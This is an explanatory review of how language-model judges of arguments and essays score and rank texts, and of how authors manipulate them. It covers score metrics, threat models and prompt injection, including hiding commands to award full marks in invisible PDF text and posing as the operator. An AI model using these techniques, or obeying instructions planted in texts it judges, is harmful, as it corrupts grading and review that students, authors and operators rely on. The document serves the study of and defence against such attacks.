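# Adversarial manipulation of language models that judge arguments

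## How language models score and rank arguments

A language model acts as a judge when someone gives it a text and instructions on what to look for, then treats its output as a verdict. The verdict may be a mark out of five, a choice between two essays or a ranking of a whole batch. Because human assessment is slow and expensive, the practice has spread from comparing chatbots to marking written exams, rating debate speeches and ranking scientific papers.

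When a verdict matters, writers have a reason to influence it. An attack on a judge is a deliberate change to a text, meant to move its score or rank without a matching change in quality. An attacker might add a line telling the judge to award full marks (an injection), or reword the text without changing its substance. Much of the experimental work on attacks used summaries, chatbot answers, mathematics solutions and paper reviews, and those results may not hold for arguments.

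### What makes an argument good

Argumentation theorists usually separate three dimensions of argument quality. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) describes them using a 2017 taxonomy by Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues. Cogency is logical quality, meaning that the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to justify it. Effectiveness is persuasive power, which depends on credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate tone and sensible arrangement. Reasonableness is how much the argument helps resolve a disagreement, including how well it answers objections.

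Take a short invented example:

> Our city should make its buses free. A neighbouring town did so last year, and car traffic there fell by a tenth. Nobody should have to choose between a bus fare and a meal.

The argument is middling on cogency. The figure is relevant, but one town in one year is little evidence, and traffic may have fallen for some other reason. The argument does better on effectiveness because it is clear, has a concrete number and ends on an emotional appeal. It is weak on reasonableness because it leaves out the obvious objection that somebody has to pay for the buses.

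Suppose the author inserts "as every transport economist knows" before the second sentence. The evidence has not changed, so the cogency score should not change either. The argument does become more effective, by definition, if the phrase persuades more people, whatever one thinks of the method, but it is no better if the phrase raises only the judge's score.

### Scores, comparisons and lists

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the security literature, write a judge as a function

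$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

where $X_n$ is the set of $n$ texts under judgement, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples), $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $R$ is the verdict. With $n=1$ the judge gives a text a score on its own, which is absolute scoring. With $n=2$ it makes a pairwise comparison, and with more it ranks a list.

In absolute scoring the simplest procedure is to take the number the model prints. But a language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next word, so behind the printed "4" there are also probabilities for 3 and 5. If the provider exposes them, the assessor can compute an expected score. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, give it as

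$$\hat{s}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k \, P(k \mid x, d)$$

where $x$ is the text, $d$ the question or source it responds to, and $K$ the top of the scale. Say the judge puts 10% on a score of 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5. The expected score is 4.2. A second argument with 30% on 3, 60% on 4 and 10% on 5 gets 3.8. Both would print as 4.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the most likely score, using four judge models and two collections of chatbot responses that people had already ranked. The expected score picked the human favourite more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. One reason is that the most likely scores often tie. On a nine-point scale, they tied for 17% of response pairs with GPT-4o as judge and for 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the judge to reason before scoring narrowed the spread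 of probabilities and often reduced accuracy. But the expected score also registers smaller changes, so an attack that never changes the printed digit can still reverse the order of two closely scored responses, a risk the paper does not examine.

A judge can score an argument on many dimensions at once. In *ConQRet*, Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024) put definitions of fifteen quality dimensions into a single prompt, asked for a rating on each, and checked the results against expert ratings of 320 arguments.

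Pairwise comparison asks for less. The basic prompt that Ocampo and colleagues used supplies Argument A and Argument B, asks which is logically (or rhetorically, or dialectically) stronger, and allows only "A", "B" or "Tie" as the reply. The trouble is that some models favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. The standard remedy is to run every comparison twice and average. If $F(x_i, x_j, d)$ is the judge's probability that the text in first position is better, then in the notation of Raina and colleagues

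$$p_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(x_i, x_j, d) + 1 - F(x_j, x_i, d)\big)$$

If the judge gives $x_i$ an 80% chance when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, $p_{ij}$ is 0.7.

These verdicts still have to become a ranking. The easy way is the mean win probability over all $N$ texts,

$$\hat{s}_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{nj}$$

(each text "meets" itself at 0.5, which does no harm to the order). The other common way is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each text a hidden strength $s$ and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap:

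$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 gives the stronger text a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Some papers write the same thing as $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$ with $\gamma = e^{s}$. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. At the best fit, each text's predicted wins add up to its observed wins:

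$$\sum_{j} p_{ij} = \sum_{j} \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

When every pair of texts is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the texts in the same order as their mean win probabilities. The two orders can differ when comparisons are missing, because only Bradley–Terry accounts for which texts each one has beaten.

Some pairs usually go uncompared, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, which take 9,900 prompts if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A sample of the pairs is enough to rank the texts. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a study that ranked 22 human and machine debaters, cites a result that about $n \ln n$ comparisons are enough, which is 68 for 22 debaters, out of 231 possible pairs. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) describes a peer-review experiment in which comparing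 under 2% of all possible pairs was enough to produce a good ranking of papers.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, distinguish a hard version of the fit, which uses only who won, from a soft version, which uses the probabilities. If the judge is consistent, both give the same ranking. But a real judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of strengths can reproduce such a loop. Qian and colleagues measure a judge's unreliability by the share of triples that form a loop, and they argue that the hard version can do better when a judge's probabilities conflict badly. The fit also needs a rule for ties; Ocampo and colleagues counted each tie as one win for each side.

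*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) gives the usual reason for asking a model to compare two texts instead of scoring each one. The scores a model gives change with the model version and the prompt, while its preferences between two texts change less.

In the remaining format, the judge receives all the candidates in one prompt and returns an ordering, so each candidate's text is present while the judge ranks the others. Shopping assistants and search tools work this way. *SCI-Defense* (2026) usually used lists of ten product listings or web pages in its experiments. Readers give almost all their attention to the top few places in such a list.

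### How closely judges match people

The most direct evidence on arguments comes from Ocampo and colleagues, who had 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) repeat 13,952 pairwise comparisons that crowdworkers had already made. The comparisons covered 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal. The models ranged from 7 to 104 billion parameters, and each judged every pair three times under each of three prompting styles. The researchers kept the majority label and ranked the arguments by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the labels. The figures below are averages over the three quality dimensions.

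| Judge | Same label as the crowdworker | Cohen's κ | Rank correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, with three worked examples | 52.9% | 0.493 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 50.8% | 0.467 | 0.466 |
| Always answering "A" | 46.9% | 0.427 | 0.121 |
| Random labels | 35.8% | 0.286 | −0.014 |

Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement, so random labels should score close to zero, but in this table they score 0.286. A κ of 0.493, which would ordinarily count as moderate agreement, should therefore be compared with the table's baselines. By that comparison, the best judge is only modestly ahead of a rule that always answers "A". Rank correlation is more favorable to the judges, because a constant answer produces almost no ranking, while Llama-70B recovers a rough version of the human one.

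Some of the shortfall must come from the human labels. A single crowdworker labelled each pair, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) suggests that agreement might have been low, since two people judging a different set of arguments picked the same one as more persuasive only 56% of the time. A language model matched the majority of the human annotators in 72% of cases. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a majority vote averages out individual quirks, but a stricter test pointed the same way. With one annotator held out at a time, the model agreed with the others at least as often as the held-out person did in 84.1% of comparisons. For persuasiveness, at least, a model judge can be about as good as one more human opinion, though a single human opinion is not very reliable.

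Results are weaker on a wider range of tasks. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets, covering five skills. Nine of the tasks concern quality, such as choosing the better of two arguments or rating one as low, medium or high. Scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed labels against false ones, averaged over the possible labels. GPT-4.1 with four examples in the prompt did best on quality, at 0.477. The same model scored 0.664 on tasks about an argument's perspective, such as whether it is for or against, and 0.560 on tasks about reasoning, such as spotting fallacies. The quality tasks mix two-way choices with six-way ratings, so 0.477 does not mean the model was right about half the time. It is still a low score, and moving to a larger model in the same family changed the quality score by only −0.025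 to +0.062. Ajjour and colleagues conclude that quality assessment is the hardest of the five skills for language models. Neither study used the newest models, which may score higher.

On longer texts, models differ from human raters in another way. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), 23 models scored 631 debate speeches on controversial topics, each rated by 15 people. The strongest models often put the speeches in much the same order as the human raters but gave systematically lower marks. This hardly matters in a ranking but matters a lot when there is a pass mark, and an author just below that mark has the most to gain from a manipulation that raises the score slightly.

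Judge models also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In the study by Ocampo and colleagues, the argument strengths derived from Qwen2.5-72B correlated at 0.83 with those from Llama-70B, but neither model's correlation with the human ranking exceeded 0.48. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases, where three judge models followed a consistent pattern that did not match the human annotators. For whole debates, *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) attributes part of the consensus among judges to shared model families. Agreement between two judge models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. It also suggests that whatever sways one judge model may well sway related models.

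### Why a judge can be manipulated

A language model receives the organiser's instructions and the author's text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ocampo and colleagues put the instructions in one message and the two arguments in another, labelled "Argument A:" and "Argument B:". *Debatable Intelligence* uses a template that pastes the speech into the instructions themselves. In both cases, the boundary between instructions and evidence is just more tokens. Training teaches models to respect such boundaries most of the time, but models have no separate channel to enforce them, unlike a well-built database, which keeps commands apart from the data a user types in. A model may therefore follow a sentence inside Argument A that looks like an instruction.

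Rewording attacks exploit a different weakness from injections, one that would remain even if the boundary were perfect. Confident phrasing, tidy structure and references usually accompany good content, so a model trained on a lot of text can predict quality fairly well from these signs, but only as long as writers aren't producing them on purpose. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model might rate an argument's logic on its confident phrasing. Their results are compatible with this. The best judge's correlation with the human scores was nearly identical for logic, rhetoric and dialectic (0.474, 0.476 and 0.469), as you would expect if it were forming a single general impression. The crowdworkers may also have scored arguments on a general impression.

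*Judging the Judges* (2026) measures the effect of several surface cues on five models judging chatbot answers. The bias towards a particular style ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the model, while the effect of position never exceeded 0.04. Three of the models favored longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), the Claude model slightly favored concise ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. An author who pads an essay without knowing which model will judge it could therefore hurt its chances, whereas polishing the style looks safer. Content also affected the judgments, as the models chose a complete answer over a truncated one between 88% and 100% of the time. Surface cues therefore probably matter most when the answers are similar in content.

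Models that score text without writing out a verdict can also be manipulated. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) collects successful manipulations of search retrievers, reward models (the scorers that developers use to train other models) and generative judges, and finds that all of them share similar vulnerabilities. This suggests that the weakness lies in learned text scoring in general, so a better prompt alone is unlikely to fix it.

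### Who attacks, and what they control

The attackers in this literature are mostly ordinary participants with a stake in the result. Raina and colleagues consider students who want a higher mark and entrants who want a better place on a benchmark. A student typically submits once and sees one grade. A model developer is in a much stronger position, because the developer controls every answer the model gives to a benchmark question and can tune the model towards whatever the judge scores highly. Debaters fall somewhere between, since they have several turns to try different approaches.

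Authors have a stake in how a model ranks conference submissions, even if people make the final decisions. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* proposes ranking papers by pairwise comparison and assigning additional human reviews to those near the acceptance line. An author who shifted a paper's rank would not get it accepted that way, but might gain or avoid an extra review.

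These people usually control only one element of $X_n$ in the function $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$. In *SCI-Defense*, the attacker is a seller on a shopping platform who can rewrite or append to their own listing, but cannot alter the other listings, the customer's query or the ranking model, and does not know what defence is in place. Customers also see the listing, so the seller has a reason to keep it readable. Essay writers and paper authors have the same reason whenever a human might read their text.

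An attacker who controls $C$, the judge's own context, can bias every verdict without changing any submission, for example by editing the scoring instructions or adding a doctored case to the worked examples. This would normally require an insider or a security breach, so experiments that give the attacker this control provide little evidence about what a student could do.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the judge. An attacker with full access to the judge's weights and internal probabilities can measure how each candidate word changes the score and search for the best one. An attacker who can only query the judge has to submit variants and watch the verdicts, which is slower, costs money and may arouse suspicion. An attacker with neither kind of access can build the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in they can run freely, and hope that it transfers to the real judge.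 Raina and colleagues expect this to work at least some of the time because models have similar training data, training methods and architectures.

Which of these levels an attacker reaches depends on the judge's operator as well as the attacker's skill. Ocampo and colleagues used only open-weight models so that others could reproduce their results, which is good scientific practice. If a school or a conference also used an open-weight model as its judge and published the model's name, every author with enough computing power would have full access to a copy.

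## Measuring the strength and success of an attack

Researchers use many measures of an attack's success, and whether an attack worked depends on which one they choose. For example, an attack can raise an argument's score by a full point without moving it ahead of any other argument, or raise it by only a tenth of a point and put it in first place.

In an invented example, arguments A, B, C and D score 4.1, 3.8, 3.5 and 2.9 out of 5. An attack adds 1.0 to the score of any argument that contains it, up to the cap of 5, without changing the argument's quality. Each author in turn adds the attack to their argument while the other three arguments stay clean.

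| Attacker | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4 | 2 |

D moves from fourth to second. The attack succeeds if D only has to overtake anyone, but fails if D has to reach first place or gain two points.

### Changes in score and verdict

The simplest measure is the score change. If $s_i$ is the clean score of text $i$ and $s'_i$ its score with the attack, then

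$$\Delta_i = s'_i - s_i, \qquad \bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

The mean in the example is 0.975, because A reaches the cap after gaining 0.9. Scores in real experiments are also capped, so answers that start with low scores have more room to rise. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, tested stylistic rewrites on judges of chatbot answers and deliberately started from good answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built a testing framework called RobustJudge and started from answers they had confirmed were poor. They also divide ten-point scores by ten, so a one-point rise appears as 0.1.

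*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) uses the absolute difference in scores, $|s'_i - s_i|$. If an attack raises one essay's score by two points and lowers another's by two, this measure averages 2 although the mean gain is zero, so it is a poor guide to whether the essays' authors benefit. It would suit a goal like that of the Kaggle contest the paper analyses, which rewarded essays on which several judges disagreed.

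For pairwise comparison, the counterpart is the verdict-flip rate, which Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, define as

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that change to favour the attacked text}}{\text{attempts}}$$

An attack can flip a verdict only when the attacker's text would otherwise lose, so it makes sense to count only those attempts. If the higher score wins, the example contains six pairings in which the attacker's text would lose without the attack. The attack flips five of them (D still loses to A), a flip rate of 83%.

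RobustJudge uses something slightly different. It sets the attacked poor answer against a good reference answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$, in both orders, and counts how often the judge fails to choose the reference:

$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[p_+^{(i)} \neq r_{\text{ref}}^{(i)}] + \mathbf{1}[p_-^{(i)} \neq r_{\text{ref}}^{(i)}]\Big)$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the verdicts in the two orders, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula counts wrong verdicts whether or not the attack caused them. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a score of exactly 50% with no attack, and RobustJudge's most effective attack scored 51% on machine translation. The attack may still have caused many of the wrong verdicts, if the same judges were rarely wrong on the clean answers, but you need the score on clean answers to know.

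### Changes in rank

Raina and colleagues wanted to compare attacks on absolute scoring with attacks on pairwise comparison. A score out of five and a win probability are in different units, so they used the average rank after the attack:

$$\bar{r}(\delta) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n'^{(m)}(\delta)$$

There are $M$ questions with $N$ texts each, and $r_n'^{(m)}(\delta)$ is the rank of text $n$ for question $m$ when only that text contains the attack phrase $\delta$. An attack with no effect leaves the average rank at $(N+1)/2$, which is 8.5 for the dataset with 16 summaries per article and 3.5 for the one with six replies per conversation. An attack that always moves its text to first place lowers the average to 1. In the four-argument example, it falls from 2.5 to 1.25.

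Average rank depends on the competing arguments' scores as well as on the strength of the attack. If the four arguments had scored 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8, an attack that added only 0.4 points to any one of them would have put it first.

Often only the top place matters. Li and colleagues define the share reaching first place among $K$ candidates as

$$\text{ASR@1}(K) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}[\text{the attacked text } i \text{ comes first in trial } j]$$

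with $S$ trials per text, for example with different rivals or a different order. In the example, three of four attackers finish first, but A was there already, so the attack puts only B and C newly in first place. The number of candidates also matters. A judge choosing at random would put the attacked text first half the time with two candidates and a tenth of the time with ten, so a rate of 30% would be unimpressive in the first case and striking in the second.

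### What counts as a success

The attack success rate turns any of these measures into a yes-or-no count:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{attempt } i \text{ meets the criterion}]$$

The criterion does most of the work. Yang and colleagues accept any strictly higher score, while Maloyan and Namiot ask for a change of at least two points or, in comparisons, a changed verdict. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, who studied models that rank search results, require first place and attack only texts that the judge had not already put there. Applied to the four arguments, the criteria give these results:

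| Criterion | Used by | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | Yang and colleagues | 4 of 4 |
| Score rises by more than quality | Li and colleagues | 4 of 4 |
| Overtakes at least one rival | (for illustration) | 3 of 4 |
| Newly takes first place | Yin and colleagues | 2 of 3 |
| Score changes by two points or more | Maloyan and Namiot | 0 of 4 |

With one attempt each, the same column gives the number of successful attackers. (The count would change again if all four attacked at once.) When authors can try repeatedly, the number of attackers and the number of successful attempts come apart. If $c_{a,k}$ is 1 when attempt $k$ by author $a$ meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, the number of successful attackers is

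$$n_{\text{success}} = \sum_{a}\max_{k}\, c_{a,k}$$

so an author who fails a hundred times and then succeeds counts once. *LLMail-Inject*, a contest in which teams tried to get injected instructions past an email assistant, shows why the failures deserve a number of their own. As *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports, the teams that eventually beat a language-model detector had made 506 submissions on average before their first success, against 89 for a simpler text classifier. Those averages leave out every team that never got through, so they probably understate the difficulty.

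The transfer rate has a similar problem with its denominator. Yang and colleagues take the rewrites that worked on one judge, give them to another, and count how many work there too:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{attacks that succeed on both surrogate and target}}{\text{attacks that succeed on the surrogate}}$$

Suppose an author builds 100 attacks. If 60 work on the surrogate and 24 of those also work on the real judge, the transfer rate is 40%. This rate is the relevant one for an author who tests every attack on the surrogate and submits only those that worked. For an author who submits without testing, the relevant rate is the share of all 100 attacks that work on the real judge, which could be as low as 24%.

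### Controls

An experiment needs an unattacked baseline because a model sometimes produces the output the attacker wants without being attacked. In the code-review task of *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long documents, one model produced that output 13% of the time with no injection and 34% of the time with the simplest injection. The injection therefore accounts for about 21 of the 34 percentage points. For paper review, the baseline was as low as 2%, so subtracting it hardly changes the result.

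A judge can give different verdicts on the same text because the software normally picks each word with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Estimates of the resulting noise vary widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the steadiest judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of items from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions. Agreement between runs was 0.265 to 0.563 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports 0.917 to 0.992 for 14 judges on the same benchmark. Different settings may explain part of the gap. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the choice of temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge.

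Averaging a judge's scores over repeated runs reduces random noise. It does not remove consistent harshness or leniency, but a constant bias cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Noise is the biggest problem when any higher score counts as a success, because an unchanged text would sometimes score higher on a second run.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can also change its verdict. *Reliability without Validity* reports that, with no attack, swapping the answers changed the verdict in 3.5% to 18.9% of MT-Bench items, depending on the judge, and in 2% to 38% of items from JudgeBench, a harder test. An experiment that moved the attacked text from second to first place could therefore record flips that the attack did not cause. Maloyan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the order. A fixed order does not create false flips as long as the baseline uses the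 same order, but it does not show whether the attack works only in one position.

The same experiment is also a good model of how to control for length and vocabulary. The researchers used an automated search to find strings of text that made small judge models prefer a chatbot answer when appended to it. These strings flipped 31% to 32% of verdicts, compared with 1.2% to 1.5% for random text of the same length and 2.8% to 3.1% for the same strings with their tokens shuffled. So extra length explains almost none of the effect, and vocabulary explains little unless the tokens are in the right order.

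Shuffling makes less sense for a rewording attack, because scrambling an essay makes it a bad essay. The nearest equivalent is an ordinary rewrite. Yang and colleagues had a model revise texts for fluency and clarity, using the same number of rounds as their attack. In a test of automated paper review with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the attack raised the average score from 5.67 to 7.63. Plain rewriting raised it to 6.84, achieving more than half of that gain without the attack's special edits.

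### Checking that quality did not rise

That plain rewriting raised scores is awkward for another reason, which is that a clearer text may deserve a higher score. RobustJudge tries to correct for this by subtracting the change in quality from the change in score. Li and colleagues call the result the improved score difference rate:

$$\text{iSDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(0.1\,(s'_i - s_i) - (q'_i - q_i)\Big)$$

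where $q_i$ and $q'_i$ are quality scores from 0 to 1 before and after the attack, produced by a separate automatic measure. For translations and summaries this is BLEURT, a trained model that compares a text's meaning with that of a reference answer. For code it is CodeBLEU, which compares structure and data flow as well as wording. For mathematics, it is whether the final answer is correct. An attempt counts as a success if its own iSDR is above zero.

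Suppose an attack lifts a translation's score from 3 to 7 out of 10 while its BLEURT score goes from 0.40 to 0.55. The judge's score rose by 0.40 on the common scale and quality by 0.15, so the iSDR is 0.25. If another attack appends nonsense, the judge's score stays at 3 and BLEURT falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the iSDR is $0 - (-0.15) = 0.15$, and the attempt counts as a success although the attacker gained nothing. This is defensible because the judge should have lowered the score, but a high success rate under RobustJudge doesn't necessarily mean that many scores went up. GPT-5 had a mean success rate of 82.8% with a mean iSDR of only 0.118, about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. RobustJudge interprets this as frequent but small manipulation. Some of it could also be text that got worse without losing marks, and the two averages don't distinguish the two.

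The subtraction also assumes that a tenth of the quality scale equals exactly one point from the judge. BLEURT's rankings of 200 outputs closely matched human ratings of correctness (a rank correlation of 0.868), but a rank correlation measures whether two scales put things in the same order, not whether their units match. CodeBLEU is sometimes wrong when an attacker leaves the working code alone and adds something around it. Human auditors judged the quality unchanged in 113 such cases, and CodeBLEU agreed in 87 of them.

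The corrected measure's largest assumption is that a reference answer exists. Where there is none, or where automatic evaluation is unreliable, Li and colleagues treat quality as unchanged and call this conservative. It is conservative only if the attack did not change quality. If the text improved, the measure counts the whole rise in score as manipulation. Most arguments have no reference answer, so for essays or debate speeches the corrected measure would usually equal the raw score change.

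There are other ways to keep an attack from improving the argument itself. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) adds persuasive language to incorrect mathematics solutions, which stay incorrect however well they read. Yang and colleagues check that rewrites keep the original meaning, and report that a language model estimated most of them to be over 90% similar to the original. Unchanged meaning is good evidence that an argument's cogency has not changed, but weaker evidence that its effectiveness has not, because effectiveness includes clarity and tone. The best check on effectiveness would probably be to have people rate the original and altered arguments without knowing which is which.

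### Why success rates from different papers do not compare

Differences in criteria are only the start. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, studied success rates for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests, and their main points carry over to judges. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

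$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. The value 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% by taking the best of 392 responses and its rival scored 31% on a single response. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, from a small Llama 2 model at high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, whereas an earlier study had reported 31% with one response per request.

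Studies of attacks on judges have the same problem. Yang and colleagues gave their own attack 25 interactions with the judge but gave each standard injection only one, so the extra tries may explain part of their attack's lead. If a judge's scores for an unchanged text were normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of 25 scores would be about one point above their average. Their comparison with plain rewriting avoids this problem because both methods had 25 rounds.

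Even within one paper, an attack's success rate can depend heavily on the format of the task. Yin and colleagues inserted text into web passages to redefine what counts as relevant, and used the small model Qwen3-1.7B as judge. The attacked passage won 3% of the time when the judge compared two passages, 71% when it picked the best of four, and 18% when it ranked all four. The rate also depends on whether invalid outputs are counted. The 71% is a share of 3,703 valid outputs, and it would be 64% as a share of all 4,096 attempts. Excluding invalid outputs is reasonable, but it raises the measured success rate of an attack that often makes the judge produce gibberish.

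Finally, someone or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. A two-point rise is a matter of arithmetic, but "the score rose and the quality did not" needs a checker, and checkers make mistakes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the checker recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of failures, then the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

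Two attacks that each succeed half the time can have different measured success rates if the checker makes different errors on them. If the checker has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first attack, the measured success rate is 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the second, the measured success rate is 46%. The checker is right 80% of the time in both cases, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors distort the comparison.

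Measured success rates are also subject to sampling error. Maloyan and Namiot report a success rate of 57.5%, plus or minus 4.2 points, from 200 trials. If the trials were independent, the usual 95% interval would be about plus or minus 6.9 points, so the published interval may be too narrow.

### Measuring a lowered score

An attacker may instead want to lower a rival's standing. In that case, the rival's score should fall, verdicts should flip against the rival, and the rival's rank should get worse. If the attacker can edit the rival's text, the quality check should confirm that the edit didn't make the argument worse, because an argument that has lost a premise deserves a lower score.

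Most attackers control only their own text, so in absolute scoring they can change a rival's rank but not its score. When D attacks in the example, B falls to third and C to fourth, while their scores stay at 3.8 and 3.5. In a pair or a list, the judge reads the texts together, so an attack might also change how it treats the rivals. Checking whether the clean texts keep their order relative to each other helps to separate the two effects. If A, B and C keep their order, D has only moved above some of them. If B drops below C and repeated runs rule out noise, the attack has probably also changed how the judge treats the rivals.

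For a whole ranking, search researchers use nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the most relevant texts are near the top of the first ten. The damage from an attack is the drop:

$$\Delta\text{nDCG} = \text{nDCG@10}_{\text{clean}} - \text{nDCG@10}_{\text{attacked}}$$

Yin and colleagues found that an attack's success rate can disagree with the damage it does to rankings. Attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries, than on a set of web passages, yet they damaged the web rankings more. One reason the measures can differ is that when one irrelevant text overtakes another, the attack succeeds but the reader is no worse off. The damage figures are also closer to a worst case than to the effect of a single attacker, because the study put the attack into every irrelevant text among the hundred candidates.

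## Instructions hidden in the text being judged

The most direct way to influence a judge is to tell it what to answer. Entrants in a public contest have done this, researchers have measured how often it works, and some scientists have tried it in real manuscripts. Depending on the model, anywhere from none to most of the attempts succeed.

### How an injection works

Suppose the writer who argued for free buses adds a final sentence telling the judge to award 5 out of 5. The operator's software builds a prompt from the scoring instructions, the argument with its added sentence, and perhaps a reminder about the answer's format. The judge reads the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and this prompt contains one to assess the argument and another to award a 5. If the model follows the added sentence, it outputs a 5 regardless of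 the argument's quality.

The sentence doesn't have to prevail every time to be useful. As a simplification, suppose that the judge obeys with probability $q$ and otherwise scores the argument as usual. If $t$ is the score that the instruction demands and $\hat{s}$ is the clean expected score, the new expected score is

$$\hat{s}' = (1-q)\,\hat{s} + q\,t$$

so the author gains $q(t-\hat{s})$. Say the bus argument has a clean score of 3, the author demands 5 and the judge obeys 40% of the time. The expected score rises to 3.8. The most likely printed score is still 3, so an operator who goes by the most likely digit would notice nothing, while one who ranks by expected score would see the argument overtake everything between 3 and 3.8.

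Many injections contain more than the command. Maloyan and Namiot divide them into three parts, adapting a scheme from HOUYI, an earlier attack on applications built on language models. The first part is plausible context, written in the vocabulary of the subject so that the passage seems to belong. The second is a break, such as a sudden change of format, which suggests that the text being judged has ended. The third is the instruction, which may demand a particular score, tell the judge to disregard the criteria, or pose as a message from the system's operator.

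If people will also read the text, the author has to hide the instruction from them. This is easy in a PDF, because software can extract text that a person can't see on the page, such as white letters on a white background. A judge that works from images of the pages would probably miss this text too. Someone who types an essay into a plain-text box can't hide the instruction this way, so they must disguise it or count on nobody reading the essay.

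Hidden text can influence a judge without containing a command. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, separates instructive attacks, which give the judge a command, from content attacks, which shift the verdict by manipulating the material it assesses. An invisible sentence claiming that leading economists endorse the bus argument would be a content attack. The distinction matters for defence because a judge that ignored every command in a submission could still be misled by a false claim in it.

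### A contest to make judges disagree

The contest "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", on the data-science platform Kaggle, invited people to attack language-model judges. Entrants submitted short essays, several models scored each one, and an essay did well if the models disagreed about it. Maloyan and Namiot, who analysed the leading entries, say the aim was to find out whether an essay could push individual judges' scores far above the group's consensus.

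To spread the judges' scores as widely as possible, an instruction hidden in an essay has to raise some scores and lower others. Asking for a high mark isn't enough, because all the judges read the same essay and will agree perfectly if they all obey.

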